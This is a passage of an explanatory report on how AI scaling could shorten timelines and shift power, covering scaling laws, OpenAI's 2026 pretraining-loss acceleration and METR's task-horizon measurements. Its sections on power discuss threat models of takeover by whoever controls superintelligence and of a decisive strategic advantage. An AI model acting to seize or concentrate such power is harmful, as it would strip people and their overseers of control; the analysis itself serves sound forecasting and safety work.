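# How AI scaling could shorten timelines and cause sudden shifts in power

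## What timelines and power discontinuities are, and how scaling could affect both

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. A power discontinuity is a large change in relative power between states, companies or other groups that happens faster than the others can respond. Some researchers link the two through scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models. They argue that more computing power, better methods and AI's own help with research bring very powerful AI sooner, and that this faster pace makes it more likely that one company, one state or a small group inside either will suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. It is possible to accept either claim without the other, and treating evidence for the first as evidence for the second causes much confusion.

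### Terms

The forecasts that matter most here concern transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Industrial Revolution is now the usual comparison. The definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, so a system that only did scientific research could qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) defines it as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

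The looser term is ambiguous. Karnofsky's short definition applies only once the world has changed, while a longer one in the same essay also covers systems capable of the tasks behind most full-time jobs, at roughly the cost of human workers. Forecasters who use different definitions can therefore agree about the technology and still give dates years apart.

A timeline is best stated as a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. In 2016, Karnofsky gave part of one when he estimated at least a 10% chance of it arriving by 2036. Timelines shorten when probability moves towards earlier years. A forecaster can move the median from 2040 to 2033 and still put a 10% chance on dates after 2060.

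Compute means the computing operations used to train or run a model, or the chips that supply them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI projects, gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If methods become three times as efficient each year, training the same model in 2024 would take about 1,000 chips. A developer that kept all 10,000 running would have roughly nine times its old effective compute without buying more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, combines the same threefold gain with 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute, for a total growth in effective compute of about 13-fold a year.

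One can also reverse the calculation and estimate how much more capability the same compute yields each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives both kinds of estimate. Neither version is as simple as the multiplication suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which most of the innovations tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale. Together, these gains came to less than a factor of ten, about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest depended on large training runs. If this is right, a developer whose compute stopped growing would also lose part of the efficiency gain.

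### The two stages of training

Leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, which predicts what comes next. After a wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

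OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence this process produces. Researchers track this stage by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. Scaling laws are formulas for how that loss falls as compute grows.

The second stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to good answers and weakens whatever led to bad ones. People can grade the answers, and so can a program when it can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful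 and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. Pretraining loss does not measure any of this learning.

Developers have also used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models do better when they use more compute to answer, so scaling can continue after training ends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures progress with a capabilities index, which gives each model a single score estimated from many standard tests. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models arrived at about that time, which suggests but does not establish that they contributed to the speedup.

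### The chain from compute to power

The argument that scaling could shorten timelines and suddenly shift power has several steps, any of which can fail. More inputs produce better models, which bring forecast dates forward. Those models then help with AI research, which speeds up progress. As progress speeds up, a follower who stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability, and the leader may turn that gap into economic, military or political power.

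The link from inputs to better models has the longest track record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI models released about four years apart. Output went from grammatical near-nonsense to competent answers about law and science. The link would break if each further multiplication of compute improved models much less, or if nobody could pay for it. At the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for each of the largest training runs cost about $500 million, and the report projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If revenue didn't keep up, compute would grow more slowly and progress would have to depend more on better methods.

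Better models are a reason to change a forecast only when they are better than the forecaster expected. Someone who correctly predicted steady progress has no reason to change the date. Test scores can also mislead forecasters, because systems often do well on tests before release and worse on real work, where goals are vague and information is missing. A forecaster who took the scores at face value would move the date too far.

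AI research could plausibly be automated early because most of it is intellectual work at a computer, and a better training algorithm can go straight into the next training run. But tests of research skill tend to have clear goals and quick results, while human researchers also have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for an experiment to finish. A model that only wrote code faster would save little of that time.

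Whether such help speeds up progress as a whole is harder to settle. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which yields better models. The loop could weaken if higher test scores bring little extra useful labour, if a shortage of chips for experiments holds that labour back, or if discoveries become so much harder to find that each round of improvement is smaller than the last. In the last case, a first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which would then manage only a factor of 1.5, and the acceleration would fade. If each generation instead keeps speeding up the development of the next, the result is what researchers call an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the odds of a self-accelerating software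 loop at roughly even.

A measured speed-up can also be a one-time jump. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered this as the default explanation for a recent leap in OpenAI's pretraining, without claiming to know that it was true. On this account, the company had failed to scale up for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Such a backlog can be applied only once, so a forecaster who mistook the jump for a new trend would expect far too much progress in the following years.

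If followers stay the same number of months behind, faster progress widens the capability gap between them and the leader. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and its GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, so a developer seven months behind in March 2026 trailed by between eight and nine points. At half that pace of progress, the same delay would have left it about four points behind. The gap may not widen, however, if the delay shrinks as the leader accelerates. Followers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can bring followers closer even when the leader keeps its weights secret, but it cannot push the frontier forward by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy.

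A lead on a capability index gives the leader power only if the leader uses it, for example to sell work more cheaply than rivals can, find flaws in an opponent's software, or watch a population with fewer police. Slow adoption would reduce the advantage, as would factories and laboratory trials that take as long as before, or rivals with enough conventional military strength to deter its use.

A shift in power counts as a discontinuity only if others cannot respond soon enough, so its speed matters as much as its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to show why responding could be difficult. The twentieth century runs at ten times its speed, so weapons and ideas arrive faster, but the people making decisions think no faster than before. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.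 The most extreme discontinuity would create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A much smaller one can still do lasting harm to those who fall behind.

Parts of this argument could hold even if others fail. If AI turned out to help little with research, ordinary scaling could still bring transformative AI sooner than people expect, and a leader could still exploit an ordinary lead. But AI-driven acceleration of research is the main reason to expect a steady lag behind the leader to grow into a wide gap, and the argument would lose that reason.

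### Early, fast and unequal

Early arrival, fast progress after arrival and unequal progress between actors are separate matters, though talk of AI "moving fast" runs them together.

Suppose that half a dozen companies on two continents develop transformative AI in the same season of 2029, and that a chip shortage then keeps further progress at its earlier pace. Timelines would have been short, but there would be no intelligence explosion and no one would have a lead.

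Progress after advanced AI arrives can be very fast without being early or unequal. For example, advanced AI could arrive in 2060, and a single international project could use it to automate research, making ten years of advances in one year and sharing all its findings with every government.

AI companies can progress at unequal rates without transformative AI, and they already have. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the leading companies had sped up at different times. OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, which carried it past its competitors. Anthropic's rate did much the same in late 2025, allowing it to catch up. After each speedup, improvement was roughly linear, as far as the sparse data can show, so the lead changed without either company's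 progress continuing to accelerate.

The same evidence can bear more strongly on some of these questions than on others. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Davidson took this as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which "could still go either way". It is weak evidence about who would be ahead, since that also depends on how much other companies have sped up, which has yet to be measured.

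### Whose power could shift

Most writing on the subject focuses on states. Negele and colleagues conclude that AGI could fundamentally alter the distribution of economic and military power between states, and they estimate that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. By the arithmetic above, Europe could lose ground even if that delay stayed the same.

Companies can gain power relative to their competitors and the governments that regulate them, particularly if a company keeps its best model internal for months before officials have anything comparable. Small groups within companies or governments can also gain power, such as a few executives who control an unreleased system, or a faction in a government or an army. Such groups have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and AI that could do the work would weaken that check. *Preparing for the Intelligence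 Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the dangers. Its proposed remedies include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping access to the best models open to many parties.

These levels can move in opposite directions. A country might overtake its rivals while power inside it passes to a handful of people, and a comparison between countries would show only the country's gain.

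### What each case tests

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss provides evidence on whether adding inputs still improves models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish provide evidence on the same link in practical work, and the revised dates of the AI 2027 forecast show how such results change a timeline. Anthropic's experience in 2026 bears on whether models help with research, and growth models on whether the resulting speed-up can sustain itself. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide evidence on whether a follower's lag stays fixed. The American nuclear monopoly and the early industrial powers are historical cases for examining whether capability leads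 to power, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, is a current one. RAND's economic simulation examines when a lead becomes permanent.

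## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, information that leading companies rarely disclose. Researchers have had formulas since 2020 for how loss changes as a developer adds compute, so anyone can now compare OpenAI's results with what steady scaling would have produced. Loss fell slowly for three years and then much faster, which does not match steady scaling, and the reason is disputed.

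### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers feed the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results to get the loss, also known as log-perplexity. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.5, and 0.22 if it gave each one 0.8.

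In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, described how pretraining loss changes with scale. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. Loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the compute, as long as none of the three was a bottleneck. Under a power law, multiplying an input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so each doubling of compute lowered the loss by about 3.4%, and halving the loss would have taken about a million times as much compute.

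Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected part of this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The 2020 results had encouraged developers to spend most of their extra compute on bigger models. After training more than 400 models, the DeepMind team concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. It then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but had learned from much less text, with about the same compute. One formula summarises the results:

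L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. No model can get a loss below E, because some of what people write is unpredictable however well a reader understands it. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. The team fitted the formula to its own data and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Another dataset would give other values.

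Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, can calculate the best split between weights and text. With that split, the formula reduces to L = E + k / C^0.154, where k is another constant. Reducing a model's loss from 0.30 above the floor to 0.27 above it multiplies the compute needed by (0.30/0.27)^6.5, or about 2 (6.5 is 1 divided by 0.154). The same 0.03 reduction from 0.15 to 0.12 above the floor multiplies it by 4.3.

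Steady scaling should therefore flatten the curve. If compute grows 4.5-fold every year, the gap shrinks by about 21% a year, so a gap of 0.30 falls by 0.062 in the first year, 0.049 in the second and 0.039 in the third. Compute would have to grow by a larger factor each year to keep the loss falling in a straight line.

### The bend in February 2026

OpenAI tests its base models on its own code because that code has never been on the public internet, so a model cannot have memorised it. The company chose this test long before it published any results. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes a discussion of it in which OpenAI staff called the internal codebase their best test text and added, "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

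Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A year at the old rate raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a year at the new rate would raise it by about 17%. Nine months at the new rate would lower log-perplexity more than three years at the old rate would.

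The sevenfold ratio is less certain than the break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The second line is based on only nine months of models, and METR left an unreleased internal OpenAI model out of the fit.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, with a huge drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and the internal model's loss is lower still. The exception in the flat years is GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5 from 2026. So OpenAI could already reach the later level a year earlier, at least when it was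 willing to train and run a bigger model. A chart of loss by release date therefore reflects both what OpenAI was able to train and what it chose to sell.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. An uncorrected switch would hide some progress around 2024 and make the old line look too flat. It could not explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

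The philosopher Toby Ord raised the more serious possibility that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly addresses this by calculating the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and each related to capability in much the same way, so code is an acceptable measure for those models. But OpenAI may still have made a large change to its own training mix in early 2026, and only the same chart for ordinary prose would rule that out.

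### How much compute the two lines imply

The scaling formula can convert each line into a growth rate for effective compute, but the rate depends on how far OpenAI's loss was above its floor, which nobody outside the company knows. The table gives the rates for three invented values of that gap, using the 2022 exponent.

| Assumed gap above the floor | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
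|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.6-fold | about 120-fold |
| 0.60 | 1.3-fold | about 7-fold |
| 1.00 | 1.2-fold | about 3-fold |

Forethought estimated that compute for the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, and effective compute about 13-fold. The old line is far below these rates in every row of the table, while the new line might be far above or somewhat below them. The exponent for code surely differs from the one for DeepMind's text, but even halving it, which squares every figure in the table, leaves the old line at 2.7-fold or less. By this arithmetic, 2022 to 2025 was unusual, because OpenAI's released models improved much less in pretraining than the industry's spending would suggest. Whether 2026 was also unusual depends on the floor.

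### Explanations for the bend

The simplest candidate explanation is more compute. A comment on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written before these models existed, predicted that training compute would stay on trend until 2026, when the first data-centre campuses drawing one gigawatt for a single AI company would be finished. One of its examples was the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle and the developer Crusoe were building for OpenAI. The timing is about right, but compute that stays on trend cannot bend the loss curve downward, so this explanation requires OpenAI to have suddenly increased its pretraining compute. OpenAI staff said in the GPT-4.5 discussion that, by convention, a whole version number stood for a hundredfold increase, which makes a half-step such as GPT-4.5 about tenfold.

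Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. That chart would largely settle what caused the bend. More compute would explain it if the points lay on one smooth scaling curve, and better methods or data would explain it if the 2026 models had losses well below that curve.

The effects of better methods are harder to separate from those of compute than the usual efficiency figures imply. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how companies calculate these figures and illustrates the method with made-up numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it credits the new methods with a gain of about threefold. But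 some methods help more at larger scale, so the company might have measured a gain of only 2.5-fold if it had tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. Davidson thinks companies probably repeat the calculation every few months, when compute has grown only modestly, so the difference is small.

The improvement from the first successful large training run after a long stall could be substantial. In Davidson's illustration, a method called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. A company that kept inventing such methods but failed to train larger models would see little benefit for years, then most of it in the first successful large run. An observer who saw only the loss curve could easily mistake this sudden improvement for a burst of invention.

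Some evidence suggests that better methods have mattered more than additional compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, who posts as Tenobrus, saying that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The remark is about the industry in general and includes no figures for OpenAI.

#### Data against architecture

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of past efficiency gains came from better training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse. Because loss depends on the text, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of by loss.

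At the largest budget tested, 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, since adding their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold yearly gain researchers often assume for the frontier.

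Pretraining data changed a great deal between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

The experiment is careful but too small to explain GPT-6.2. Its budget of 10^19 operations is a millionth of the 10^25 in Davidson's example. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and so gains a lot from clean text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think their method undervalues work on models, since much of that work made huge training runs possible. For example, an improvement that prevents crashes in a run across thousands of chips shows no benefit in an experiment that doesn't need that many.

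A change in the data may therefore explain part of the bend. This makes the bend somewhat harder to interpret, because such a change could lower the loss on code without making models better at much else.

#### AI help and catching up

The explanation that would matter most for timelines is that AI sped up the research itself. By 2026, OpenAI's models were doing much of the company's coding and some of its research, and METR had measured a research acceleration at Anthropic. But the loss record can't show whether people or AI had the ideas behind a better model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. That forecast is about the next bend, and if AI had already caused most of this one, he would probably have emphasized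 it more.

The rival explanation is the one-time backlog that gw described, left by two years of failed scale-ups. The evidence for it is mostly timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together, and Spud appeared in about March 2026, almost exactly at the kink. gw inferred from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2's pretraining followed five to six months later. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more further scale-ups on chips it already had. The comment criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its analysis.

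Anthropic's loss curve is close to a control case for OpenAI's. In an update to its analysis, METR noted that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, Techkoll reports. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Because the companies used different test data, the shapes of their curves can be compared directly but not their loss levels. If OpenAI's faster decline were mainly a recovery from a stall, a company that never stalled should show a weaker speedup or none. Anthropic's speedup is weaker, which fits that explanation.

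Catch-up from a backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. New data centres and AI assistance could each have helped both companies in 2026. Catch-up probably accounts for most of OpenAI's sevenfold change, and a smaller acceleration common to both companies for the rest.

Models from the next year or so should help distinguish them. If the catch-up account is right, the backlog will run out and the curve should then flatten as the scaling formula predicts. If loss is still falling by 0.156 a year in late 2027, when each further step requires more compute than the last, the catch-up account will be hard to defend. OpenAI's unreleased model shows only that the fall had not ended by November 2026.

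### Why the capability indexes did not bend

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own version shows a break in early 2026, though one would expect scores to jump if base models had suddenly started improving seven times faster.

OpenAI's loss fell faster while Epoch AI's index kept its earlier pace, and the reverse also happened. The index's 2024 speed-up, which nostalgebraist traced mostly to OpenAI, came in the middle of the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

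In a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarised, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that OpenAI's models improved from 2024 mainly by making better use of their output, which raised their scores without changing their loss. Loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time, but a finished model answering a hard question may write thousands of tokens, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Two models with the same loss can differ widely in how much they gain from this writing, and the tests behind both indexes let models write freely. The balance between lower loss and better use of output as sources of improvement has since changed.

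METR labels such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits 2024 well, since reasoning models arrived that year. It fits 2026 only if, by coincidence, gains from longer answers slowed just as gains from pretraining picked up, and by about enough to keep the index on its earlier trend. Another possibility is that lower loss takes time to improve scores, because developers need months to build the later stages of training on a new base model. The models released in 2026 are not yet enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

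When Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, he made a related argument that loss doesn't capture some gains in capability. Large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic had greatly improved capability, including on Epoch's index, while barely changing loss. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to treating it as a measure of the finished system. His objection matters because Pachocki wants companies to base shared limits on loss.

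Lorica points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster in 2025 who tracked only pretraining loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models came without lower pretraining loss. The estimate used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its base model's loss and its release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about 52% of the yearly gain came without any improvement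 in loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

The release date in that formula stands for everything besides pretraining that improved over time, including later training and using more compute to answer. It may also reflect training aimed at the benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, even a permanent sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss would speed up only about half of what drives capability, and a forecaster who moved every date seven times closer would be making a large mistake.

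The comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the gains around 2025 came from developers rapidly raising the compute they spent on reinforcement learning until it approached what they spent on pretraining. Once the two amounts are equal, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. The comment estimated the lasting effect as a one-time advance of less than a year's worth of progress.

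### How long compute can keep growing

Both stages of training, and the methods that work best at large scale, therefore depend on the supply of compute. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run increases about 90-fold in three years and about 1,800-fold in five. Better chips provide part of that growth. The rest must come from more chips and longer runs, which require more buildings, electricity and money.

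In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, around 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power was the tightest constraint, followed by the production of advanced chips. They expected single campuses of one to five gigawatts by then, and larger totals if a developer spread one run over several sites. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, as much as 4 to 16 of the first gigawatt campuses of 2026 combined.

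Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that gigawatt-scale data centres take one to four years to reach a gigawatt after construction starts. On the 4.5-fold annual trend, the largest training run grows about 20-fold during a two-year build. A company that wants to stay on the trend must therefore commit to a site long before it knows whether its current models will pay for it. Capacity also jumps when a campus opens, so some bends in the loss curve may reflect construction schedules.

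Companies may run short of money for larger training runs before they run short of electricity. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Cottier and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, starting from the $500 million given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the cost would reach about $7 billion after three years and $40 billion after five. Companies will pay such sums only if revenue grows roughly as fast, or if investors believe it will.

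Text could run out as well. Patel and Han observe that nobody is producing another internet, and that developers can gain only so much by filtering the existing one. Companies already train on model-written text, but the experiment did not test how much this can add to the supply. If it adds little, the main source of past efficiency gains would weaken. Patel and Han also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the work on data is trying different data and seeing which model does better, which automated researchers could plausibly do.

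These limits affect how a forecast spreads probability across years as much as they affect its median date. Compute can probably keep growing quickly until about 2030, but sustaining that growth will be much harder afterwards. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI mostly requires more compute should therefore put extra probability on the next few years and a lower yearly probability on those that follow. Someone who expects AI to take over the search for better methods has less reason to make this adjustment, because methods could keep improving even with a fixed stock of chips.

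## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

Pretraining loss measures a base model's predictions, so it doesn't show how much work the finished model can do. METR measures that with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Over the six years to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three and a half months. If the faster pace lasts, the horizon will reach any later milestone in about half the time it would take at the older pace. But the evidence comes mostly from software tasks that a program can grade, and models do much worse on the work that AI companies and research groups actually give them.

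### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

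METR first hired professionals and timed them on the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The team collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

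Next, 13 AI models attempted the tasks as agents, meaning that a program let each model run commands and see the results. Each model had about eight tries at each task, and the team counted every try as a success or a failure. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve to each model's results gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is 50%.

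Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1 (with natural logarithms). The formula then reduces to p = h / (h + t), which predicts that the model would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates with new results, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of similar length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.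 A task counts as long only if it is hard to divide. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

### The doubling time and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. The researchers trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise every horizon but leave the growth rate roughly unchanged.

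Models from 2024 already seemed to be improving faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares doubling times on the old and new sets.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
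| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row mixes old and new results because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. On either task set, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, which is consistent with accelerating progress. But the measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although none of those models had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

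On November 20, 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Three and a half months is therefore a fair round figure for the doubling time since 2024.

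### How the slope moves a date

Suppose a model released in May 2026 has a 16-hour horizon. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would then require a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 24 months at seven months per doubling, until May 2028, or about 12 months at three and a half months per doubling, until May 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and put the same milestone between late 2028 and early 2031.

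The faster pace might also end. If growth continued at that pace for six more months and then slowed to the earlier rate, horizons would reach about 52 hours by November 2026 and 167 hours about a year later. Forecasts based on horizons, including AI 2027, depend heavily on which of these paths the forecasters choose.

An error in the starting point matters less. If the model's true horizon were 8 hours instead of 16, a horizon of one working month would arrive one doubling later, which is three and a half months at the new pace.

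### Why the newest models are hard to measure

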